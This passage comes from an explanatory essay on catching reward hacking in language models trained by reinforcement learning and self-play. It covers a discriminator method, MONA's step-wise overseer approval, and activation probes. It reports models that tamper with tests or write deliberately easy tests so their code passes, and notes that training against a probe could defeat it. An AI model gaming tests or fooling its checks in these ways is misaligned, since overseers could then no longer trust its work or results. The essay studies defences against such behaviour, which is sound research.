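where *d* is how common that kind is among the demonstrations and *m* is how common it is among the model's accepted outputs. In this experiment, 10% of the demonstrations themselves tampered with the tests. Suppose the model tampers in 96% of its accepted outputs. If the discriminator looks only at whether the tests have changed, tampering earns 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.09, while an honest solution earns 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04), or about 0.96. Training then favours honest solutions. In the experiment, tampering rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, as this explanation would predict.

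Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations for this puzzle came from another language model, o4-mini. A separate task used human corrections to faulty programs. The method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping changes small, whereas ordinary RLVR tended to rewrite the whole program.

A shortcut that resembles the demonstrations would still pass. In both tasks, the discriminator received only the finished files or code, so it did not check the chain of thought. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that training can be unstable and that results depend on which features the discriminator receives. When they gave it complete stories in a writing task, it focused on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down.

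Self-play adds a further difficulty because a proposer writes new problems for which no demonstrations exist. When these problems are unlike the old ones, good solutions may look unfamiliar, and a discriminator could penalise a useful discovery for its unfamiliarity, just as it penalises a shortcut.

### Approval before action

Some shortcuts take several steps, and each step may look harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses these by changing which rewards can reinforce a step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step *t* gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. In MONA, it gets credit only for its own reward, $r_t$, and an overseer's approval, $a_t$:

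$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k \ge t} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

The overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task, without waiting for the outcome. The model can therefore learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer considers sensible in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, because it could then pass them more easily. With MONA, passing the tests could not reinforce how the model had written them. The overseer approved the tests only if they looked like good tests, so the model had no incentive to make them easy. The overseer did not have to recognise the complete two-step shortcut for this to work.

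Rewarding each step by the overseer's approval lowers performance, because the model won't learn a useful step if the overseer doesn't understand why it helps. The loss is smaller when the overseer is better at judging long-term value, but the model still can't easily learn plans that go beyond the overseer's foresight.

That is a serious sacrifice in self-play. AlphaGo Zero was valuable because it learned from results which moves worked, including moves that human players might not have approved. Under MONA, someone would have to judge those moves before the game was over. The method makes more sense for tasks such as writing software, where people can recognise a sensible step and a harmful surprise may be worse than some lost performance.

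MONA also does not prevent shortcuts that fit into a single step. A model that writes a whole program in one response can still exploit weak tests, and it can learn to write steps that merely look good to the overseer. Developers would need to combine MONA with a better check on each step.

### Looking inside the model

These methods all judge what a model writes or does. A probe of the network's internal activations might catch a shortcut that leaves no trace in the text. To build one, researchers would label accepted answers as honest or as shortcuts and train the probe to tell them apart. They would then have to test it on kinds of shortcuts that were absent from the training examples, since a probe may learn to recognise one kind but not others.

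Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment is somewhat encouraging because a probe could still distinguish true statements from false ones after the models had begun to bluff. But a probe for truth might not detect a shortcut such as listing the eastbound trains, since the list contains no false statement. Their models also trained on fixed problems rather than by self-play. Researchers have studied AlphaZero, which did train by self-play, but they looked for chess concepts rather than faulty strategies.

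False alarms would limit what a probe could do alone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accepted answers are shortcuts, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest answers. It would flag 90 shortcuts and 495 honest answers, so only 15% of the flagged answers would be shortcuts. If 4,000 of the 10,000 answers were shortcuts, that share would rise to 92%. The probe would therefore be better at showing that a shortcut had become common than at identifying rare cases.

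A probe with many false alarms could still save auditors time. In the first example, an auditor who read only flagged answers would find a shortcut in about one of every seven, compared with one in a hundred if they chose answers at random. Auditors would still need to check some answers at random to find shortcuts that the probe misses. Using the probe's output as a reward would be riskier, because training might change the internal values until the probe stopped working, without removing the shortcut.

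Helff and colleagues' train puzzles would be convenient for testing this, because their renaming test labels shortcuts automatically. Researchers could train a probe on shortcuts from early in training and measure its accuracy and false alarms later in the run. They could then add a proposer to see whether the probe still works when the problems change along with the solver.
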